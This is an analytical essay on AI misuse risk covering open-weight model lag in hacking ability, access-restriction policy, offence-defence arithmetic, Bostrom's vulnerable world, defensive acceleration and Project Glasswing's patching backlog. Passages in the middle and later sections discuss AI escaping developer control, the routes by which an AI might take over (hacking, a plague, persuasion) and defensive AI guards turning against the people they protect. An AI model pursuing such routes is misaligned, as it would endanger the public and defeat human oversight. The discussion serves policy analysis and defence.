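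The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days. It found an average lag of four months for January to late May 2026, but it used a generous test that counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose to six months. Epoch AI had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the general lag hasn't been shrinking.

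Both estimates may be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, which makes the true lag longer. The extra time doesn't help defenders much unless the companies tell them what those models can do.

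#### Cyberattacks

For misuse, the lag in particular dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general ability. In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025, although AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

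The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026. The lag in hacking was therefore about two months shorter than the lag in overall ability. Other estimates for hacking fall in the same range. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months across 291 tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

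The averages can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts.

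Its successor, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has gone further. In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on simulated networks with stronger security than before. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on the first network and Mythos 5 in two, and that each successful attack with the Kimi model cost about $42. Neither could break into AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results don't show that either model could get into a well-defended company.

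Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out five months after the release of Mythos 5, so the lag has stayed about the same since July. But the danger has grown, because a model that anyone can download has now reached the hacking ability of the closed models of April 2026, in which AISI saw some of its largest jumps. Martin also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of the best closed models of December 2026 in 2027.

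#### Home computers

The best open-weight models are too big to run at home. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, while a good gaming graphics card has a few dozen.

Smaller models take longer to catch up, but the lag is still short. An August 2025 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. That figure is old for this field, but Epoch AI lists no newer one.

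A criminal who can rent a server for a $42 attack has little need to wait for a version that runs on a home computer. But the server's owner might notice the attack and cut the customer off. When the model runs on the criminal's own machine, there is no outside owner who could do this.

#### Biology

Comparable figures for biological capabilities are much harder to find, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI was testing whether the model would answer and did not check whether the answers were right.

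Comparing models' general ability gives a rough guess of how long a dangerous capability stays in few hands. In February 2025 OpenAI warned, in a statement Toner cites, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The warning concerned a research tool built on a version of its o3 model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. If biological skill keeps pace with general ability, which it may not, anyone could download an equally capable model within about a year of the warning.

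### The plan to keep dangerous capabilities locked up

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has the clearest plan for keeping dangerous capabilities out of most hands. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep these capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states indefinitely, a policy called nonproliferation. For rival great powers, they propose a form of deterrence in which each threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. The nonproliferation plan is modeled on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it has three parts.

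- **Chips.** Governments would keep track of every high-end AI chip, as they do with uranium. They would monitor shipments, keep inventories, stop smuggling and require chips that can report their location. They would also have to check that owners really scrap their obsolete chips.
- **Weights.** Companies would protect the weights of their most advanced models from theft. Fixing flaws in their computer systems is the easier half of this. It is harder to guard against employees, some of whom might leak a model out of conviction.
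- **Safeguards.** Companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to make known pathogens. They would also need to know who their customers are.

Chip controls can keep an attacker from training or running a large model, securing the weights can keep the attacker from copying one, and safeguards make it harder to misuse one through its developer's own service. But if any capable developer publishes a model that is just as good, secure weights and safeguards no longer help, and only the chip controls are left.

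Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan, including that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that society can't reliably prevent them at present. But she objects to the word "indefinitely". Chip controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but she considers them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight in a basement. As the cost of a dangerous capability falls, the controls would have to reach further into private life while becoming less effective.

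Events in 2026 support her. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its model Mythos. The order couldn't stop a company in Beijing from training a model as good at hacking and giving it away five months later. A defender of nonproliferation could answer that nobody has tried the full plan, which still lacks a ban on publishing dangerous models. Such a ban would need China's agreement, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

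### Adaptation buffers

Toner's alternative is to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear warning and wide availability. The buffer can be longer than the lag because the warning can come before a capable model exists. For example, if tests give a clear warning three months before a closed model is released, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the release, the buffer is eight months.

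There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay its end with limited, targeted restrictions on access. Toner values the existing habit of keeping frontier models private at first, and doesn't mind if people call that nonproliferation. The other is to start the buffer earlier with better forecasts. She points to trials in which companies measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. In the example, either a forecast two months earlier or a release two months later extends the buffer to ten months. The earlier forecast is easier to get because one company can produce it alone, while the later release requires the cooperation of every developer who could publish first.

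A longer buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. Toner's suggestions include helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, using the best models to build defensive software before attackers get equivalent ones, and stockpiling protective equipment for epidemics. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a powerful hacking model, is an attempt at the second. In 2025, Toner could still describe the lag as months or years. A buffer of only a few months may be long enough to fix known software flaws but is hardly long enough to develop a new kind of vaccine, so such work has to begin before there is a clear warning.

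She does not claim that her approach will succeed. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she thinks the world's chances are poor. In some cases there may also be no buffer at all. For example, someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Her argument also leaves out loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work with such machines. The buffer is also poorly suited to this problem. It protects people while only a few careful companies have a capability, but a model that escapes its developer's control can do harm even when no other company has it.

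The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two and worry at least as much about AI taking over as about terrorists. She could support much of what they propose. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly want to prevent misuse and set no end date.

### What restricting access can still buy

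When a dangerous capability stays in few hands for about five months, even a two-month delay is worth having because it would give defenders 40 percent more time. But a delay is hard to get because the capability spreads as soon as any developer that has it publishes its weights. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If all Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the lag on that day would have been only 84 days longer.

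Developers can also weaken a model before they publish it. According to Maier, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and, as Martin notes, refused none of the tasks. The reduction may have helped, since the original version might have done even better, but it did not keep a serious hacking ability out of public hands.

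People disagree about whether governments should go further. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. For now, the American government isn't restricting open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk don't cover these models so far.

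The case for protecting weights from theft is stronger, and it doesn't depend on who is right about open release. The lags above are all for rivals who had to build their own models. A thief would have the best model in the world on the day of the theft, without any safeguards that run on the developer's servers, and defenders would lose all five months. Good security at a handful of companies prevents that without restricting anyone else, and Toner and Hendrycks can both support it.

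## When can defence keep up with attack?

Once almost anyone can get a dangerous capability, the harm it does depends largely on the offence-defence balance, an idea from the study of land warfare. Glaser and Kaufmann define this balance in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1.

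A single ratio can misdescribe the balance between attack and defence, because the balance often changes with how much the two sides spend. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go round it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, therefore ask what happens when both sides invest more. AI makes this question urgent because a program that finds flaws costs little to copy, so it acts like a large increase in investment on both sides.

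### When more investment favours the defender

Suppose a piece of software has *N* undiscovered flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defenders find and fix *D*. Each flaw the attacker finds has a *D*/*N* chance of being one the defenders have fixed, so the attacker is left with an average of *A*(1 − *D*/*N*) usable flaws. For software with 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

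| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching by both helps the attacker. Once each side has found more than half the flaws, the defenders have already fixed most of what the attacker finds. If the defenders have found and fixed 90 of 100 flaws, even an attacker who outspends them and finds all 100 can use only ten.

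Garfinkel and Dafoe show that growing investment favours attackers first and defenders later whenever four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop nearly everything there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where the defender's cover is thin.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at any of them.

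The second condition is the most likely to fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship defending itself against missiles. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target and both sides fire ten, two missiles get through on average. If both sides fire 100, 20 get through. More investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors packed densely enough to form a solid wall around the ship would get in each other's way. Phishing may be similar, since even well-trained staff sometimes click on the wrong link. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found offence is currently ahead in biosecurity.

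The software model also makes simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but if both use similar AI tools they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. On the other hand, it assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. In practice, programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also counts a flaw as closed once the defenders find it, although some organisations take months to install a fix.

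Above all, defenders have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the theory to organisations with weak security, points out that attackers gain the advantage if they invest and defenders don't. In the example above, if the attacker finds 90 flaws instead of 10 while the defenders still find 10, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 81. A small hospital could therefore become much less safe while a large bank becomes safer.

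Some researchers think attackers have a built-in advantage, because they need only one success and can easily retry after a failure, while defenders have to make repairs without interrupting the service. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend the same targets under identical conditions. Even when a defence counted only if the service kept running, the attackers' and defenders' success rates didn't differ significantly. That doesn't prove the sides are equal, and agents have improved a great deal since. But the result suggests that much of the attackers' advantage comes from slow repairs and neglected systems, which money and effort can fix.

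### Repeated attempts and layered defences

Widespread access also increases the number of attempts. If 100 independent attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
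|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If AI makes attempted attacks ten times as common, defenders have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about a tenth of what it was just to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose the 1 per cent is instead the chance that a defence has a flaw that lets every attempt through. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is then 99 per cent. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the table shows, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last.

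Defenders can make a successful attack unlikely by combining imperfect defences. Suppose a company has an email filter, a second check at login and an alarm for unusual downloads, and each stops 90 per cent of attempts. If the three layers are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 attempts, will get through. But if all three rely on the same AI model, and 5 per cent of attempts use a trick that the model can't recognise, about 50 in 1,000 will get through, even though each layer may still stop 90 per cent. A fourth layer based on the same model would hardly help.

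The same arithmetic can work against an attacker who has to complete many steps, as in AISI's simulated 32-step attack. If a defender had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, they would notice about four out of five such attacks before the end. They would still have to react in time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks", in which AI breaks into a system within minutes, before anyone can respond.

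### Why an irreversible harm is different

A society can live with a defence that sometimes fails if defenders learn from the failures. Suppose thieves succeed ten times in the first year, and defenders learn enough from each year's thefts to halve the number in the next. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20 however long the thieves keep trying. Insurance can spread the cost, and the victims survive to benefit from what everyone has learned.

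Now suppose that a single successful attack would do irreversible damage and that the chance of one is 1 per cent a year. Nobody can learn from the first success, so unless something else lowers the risk, the chance of getting through a century without one is again about 37 per cent. But if defenders can halve the risk every year, for example by studying near misses, running tests or learning from smaller accidents of the same kind, the chance that one ever happens is only about 2 per cent. A danger without such warning signs is therefore much worse than one with them, even if both start at 1 per cent a year.

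*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of an arms race in which AI improves both attacks and defences. In the model, the attackers' advantage in causing system-wide damage grows over time, and only structural changes made in advance reduce the irreversible part of the harm. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not findings about real attacks, but they show how defenders could do better against ordinary attacks every year and still fall further behind on the worst ones.

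### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology made irreversible harm easy to cause. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks we are lucky that real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

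He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

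Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could devastate a world like this.

- It could let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as in the example of the easy nuclear bomb.
- It could give powerful states a strong reason to use destructive weapons, for example by making whoever strikes first almost safe from retaliation.
- It could reward very many people for doing slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Climate change would be a case of this if the same emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
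- It could carry a hidden danger, so that even careful and cooperative people would set off the disaster by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

The first is closest to the misuse of AI. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. The harm they could do depends on the weapon. If a team of five needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years.

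#### Why he turns to surveillance

Bostrom considers the milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would also be a catastrophe. Governments can't restrict materials that are already everywhere, and the threat of prison doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a handful could be enough to cause the destruction. He favours developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, but this can't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection.

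That leaves much stronger global governance to restrain states and much stronger policing to restrain individuals. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He also argues that governments may need to build such a system before the danger appears, since they might have only hours or days to act once somebody publishes a simple recipe for mass destruction.

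A system for detecting plotters would have to be extremely accurate. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it flags about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter after a few cities had been destroyed. Even then, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

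Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also concedes that such powers could protect a despotic government from rebellion, and he leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

#### The main objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the most lethal weapons had become far deadlier over time, but that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar. This is good evidence against a steady trend, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which would by definition break with the past.

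*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that most dangerous technologies have antidotes and that faster progress would bring the antidotes sooner. Suppose a dangerous invention is 10 years away and its antidote is 14 years away. Doubling the speed of progress brings them to five and seven years, which cuts the period of danger from four years to two. But the antidote also has to be put into use, and building factories or replacing old equipment may not speed up with research. If putting it into use takes three years at either speed, the period of danger shrinks only from seven years to five, and it begins five years earlier.

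Other critics think Bostrom's proposed solution would create dangers of its own. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in a novel by Liu Cixin, so the size of the effect is unknown. He would prefer to map possible technologies in advance to find out which are dangerous. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object that somebody has to decide what protecting humanity requires, and fear that a global security elite would pass off its own interests as everyone's.

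These objections make a good case against building the surveillance system now to guard against a danger that may not exist. They don't show how a free society would survive if someone found an easy and unstoppable means of mass destruction. The best hope is that such means are rare, or that defenders can find ways to stop them first.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make protection easier without giving anyone that much power. His approach, defensive acceleration, is described in *d/acc* (2025) and involves speeding up technologies that are naturally more useful for protecting than for destroying, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He doesn't rank these technologies strictly, but he picks out three kinds of defence by asking how an AI would take over the world.

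An AI might hack our computers, so he wants software that mathematicians or machines can prove correct, programs isolated from one another, and secure hardware. It might release a plague, so he wants air filters, cheap devices that detect viruses in the air, sewage monitoring for early warning, and vaccines that any modern medical facility can make from published instructions. Or it might persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, so he wants tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts.

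Many of these defences work without identifying the attacker. An air filter removes a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that fades away even though only 60 per cent of people follow the basic precautions, because filters have already reduced its spread. In the arithmetic above, filters and alarms are separate layers, and a weakness in one needn't affect the other.

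He prefers this to central control because central authorities are often dangerous themselves. His examples are the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's slowness to admit that the virus spreads through the air. He thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own from safety rules. He also thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, since people who can't protect themselves tend to end up ruled by whoever promises to protect them.

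The criticism he takes most seriously is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which would leave society without the decades it needs to improve its air and software. He proposes two stopgaps. The milder one is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. The other is the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. To make that possible, large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new permission every week.

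The second stopgap is also a form of central control, but it controls machines rather than people and divides power among several bodies. Like Suleyman's choke points, it works by slowing development. Without this stopgap, Buterin's programme depends on early investment, much of which would have to come from people who earn no profit from it.

### Can good AI stop bad AI?

People who oppose restrictions often say that good AI will stop bad AI. Clem Delangue makes a version of this argument for open-weight models. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) makes a more careful one. It calls for specialised models that learn what normal activity looks like and react to departures from it. Banks already use such models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Others could watch for strange voltages in a power grid or check orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens.

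The claim that defence can keep up with attack is most convincing where both involve the same kind of work. An AI that can find a software flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it permanently. Developers can also give defenders the better model by letting them use it before its wider release. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, good AI could then get defenders past the turning point while attackers were still at an early stage.

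The argument that defence can keep up is much less convincing when fixing a problem is harder than finding it. An AI can design a vaccine in a day, but that doesn't produce a billion doses. It can also recommend a repair that a water company has no staff to install. Nouri accepts that small utilities, schools and local governments would need public help, and that defensive models would need protection against tampering. If thousands of organisations relied on the same model, a trick that fooled it once might work on all of them.

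The slogan also assumes that the good AI will stay good. To stop an attack within minutes, defenders have to let an AI act without waiting for approval, and the access this requires would make the AI's own failure dangerous. Buterin therefore wants defences that keep people safe without assuming that good AIs are in charge. Unlike a filter or software proven correct, an AI guard might turn against the people it protects, and a second guard built on the same model could fail in the same way.

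## What happened when defenders got powerful hacking tools first?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The programme, Project Glasswing, let the makers of important software look for and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Their head start lasted about seven months, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a trial of an adaptation buffer.

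### From a flaw to a repaired computer

Finding a flaw protects nobody until people have done four more jobs, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest.

| Step | Who does it | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A researcher or an AI model searches the code | Very little, now that models search so fast |
| Checking | A security expert reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is | There are too few experts, or one wrongly decides that the flaw is harmless |
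| Disclosing | The finder privately tells the people who maintain the software | The finder holds reports back until someone has checked them |
| Patching | The maintainers write, test and publish a correction, called a patch | The maintainers may be unpaid, and the repair may affect much of the program |
| Installing | Everyone who runs the software installs the patch | Some don't know they run it, or fear that the patch will break something |

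By convention, the finder publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears within that time. The deadline pressures the maintainers to fix the flaw, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. Users need to hurry because the patch also helps attackers work out what was wrong with the old version.

Glasswing went very differently for companies that write and run their own software than for open-source software, which anyone can use and change. Such a company controls every step, from finding a flaw to installing the patch. With open-source software, a stranger may find the flaw, a few volunteers may have to write the patch, and thousands of organisations may have to install it.

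### What Glasswing found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, meaning flaws rated high or critical, the top two grades of severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

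Companies could also repair their own code quickly. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Businesses using a publicly available Claude model to scan their own programs fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Because only some partners answered its survey, Anthropic estimates by extrapolation that the true impact is at least five times higher. Some of the verified flaws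 may not have been repaired.

The records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Experts, nearly all from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were serious. If the rest of the 6,202 were similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

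Few of them had been repaired. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. For flaws of every severity, the totals for that day were 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or about 6 per cent (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

Anthropic gave three reasons: most of the 90-day periods had barely begun, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

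### The dispute over the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it weird that almost nothing had been patched, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

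Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details. Mozilla's results suggest that the model was a real advance, at least over Anthropic's older one. But Schneier's complaint about patching has held up well.

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for its open-source work listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12 per cent. The reports made by 22 May were all well over 90 days old by then. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those early reports, about 60 per cent of the early reports still had no known patch. Some of these may have been false alarms, or flaws that maintainers had fixed without announcing it.

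Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared Anthropic's claims with its public list of findings. He accepts that AI is valuable for finding flaws but doubts many of Anthropic's other claims. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them.

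Garrity's harshest figure, from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is that Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes to the public list between early September and early November. In November the list showed 217 fixes, while the dashboard showed 629, up 208 since September. Garrity suspects that nobody reviews the list carefully enough, in which case it is a poor measure of how fast people are patching. But even the dashboard's 208 fixes in two months are very few compared with nearly 12,000 new findings.

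The quality of the reports also matters, because maintainers have to spend time on the bad ones. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he received 45 reports and had gone through 34 of them by 6 November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and that six were real but minor. Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 94.2 per cent covers only findings that an outside firm has reviewed. It also counts flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers may never fix. By November, maintainers had received 5,087 reports, of which 3,225 had come straight from Anthropic without that review.

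VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or people may have fixed them in time. The finding provides little evidence about the thousands of flaws that are not yet public.

### Why a backlog can leave users worse off

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic and its reviewers reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if they received no new reports. If the unreviewed reports contain the same share of false alarms as the ones Stenberg checked, the backlog is about 2,650 and would take a little over two years to clear. Maintainers would have had to deal with reports six to seven times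 as fast to keep the backlog from growing.

Listing flaws in software does no harm by itself, because the flaws already existed. But attackers get similar tools a few months later. Suppose a set of programs has 1,000 flaws. Without AI, attackers find ten of them in a year. With AI, they find 300, but by then defenders have found all 1,000 and patched some of them. If the patches are spread evenly across the flaws, the results are as follows.

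| | Flaws attackers find | Share already patched | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| AI on both sides, slow patching | 300 | 12% | 264 |
| AI on both sides, fast patching | 300 | 97% | 9 |

The defenders in the second row know about every flaw, yet their users are far worse off than before. They have to patch about 97 per cent of the flaws to make users as safe as they were. The 300 is an invented figure, and if attackers found only 20 flaws, patching half would be enough.

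The same flaw often turns up in more than one search. By November, Anthropic had marked over 1,600 of its findings as duplicates. This overlap helps defenders only if they patch promptly, because attackers also have time to find a flaw that is left in a queue for months.

AI can help write the patches, and many of Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview for that. But AI-written patches can introduce new flaws (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026), so somebody still has to review them. In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching and for automating it. The fund addresses the right problem, although credits don't give volunteers more time.

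### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The clearest case of a race to patch a flaw before attackers could exploit it involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The case also shows how a flaw can get stuck at the checking step. In 2024 Mihail Kirov helped audit PHP's core and reported two problems in the part of the code that later caused the emergency. Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Kirov's own account, says the auditors filed one as a mere crash. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the bugs found that year stayed in the code because nobody knew how to exploit them.

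Two years later, three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks. One was the security company Calif, which succeeded in early August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one of the complaints about Glasswing. Maintainers usually know better than Claude how serious a flaw in their software is, but a flaw that experts could safely call minor in 2024 may be dangerous once an AI tries to exploit it.

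Calif told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, and a small group worked on the repair in secret for about ten weeks. The repair changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The group planned to give it to the biggest web hosts first and to publish it on 21 October.

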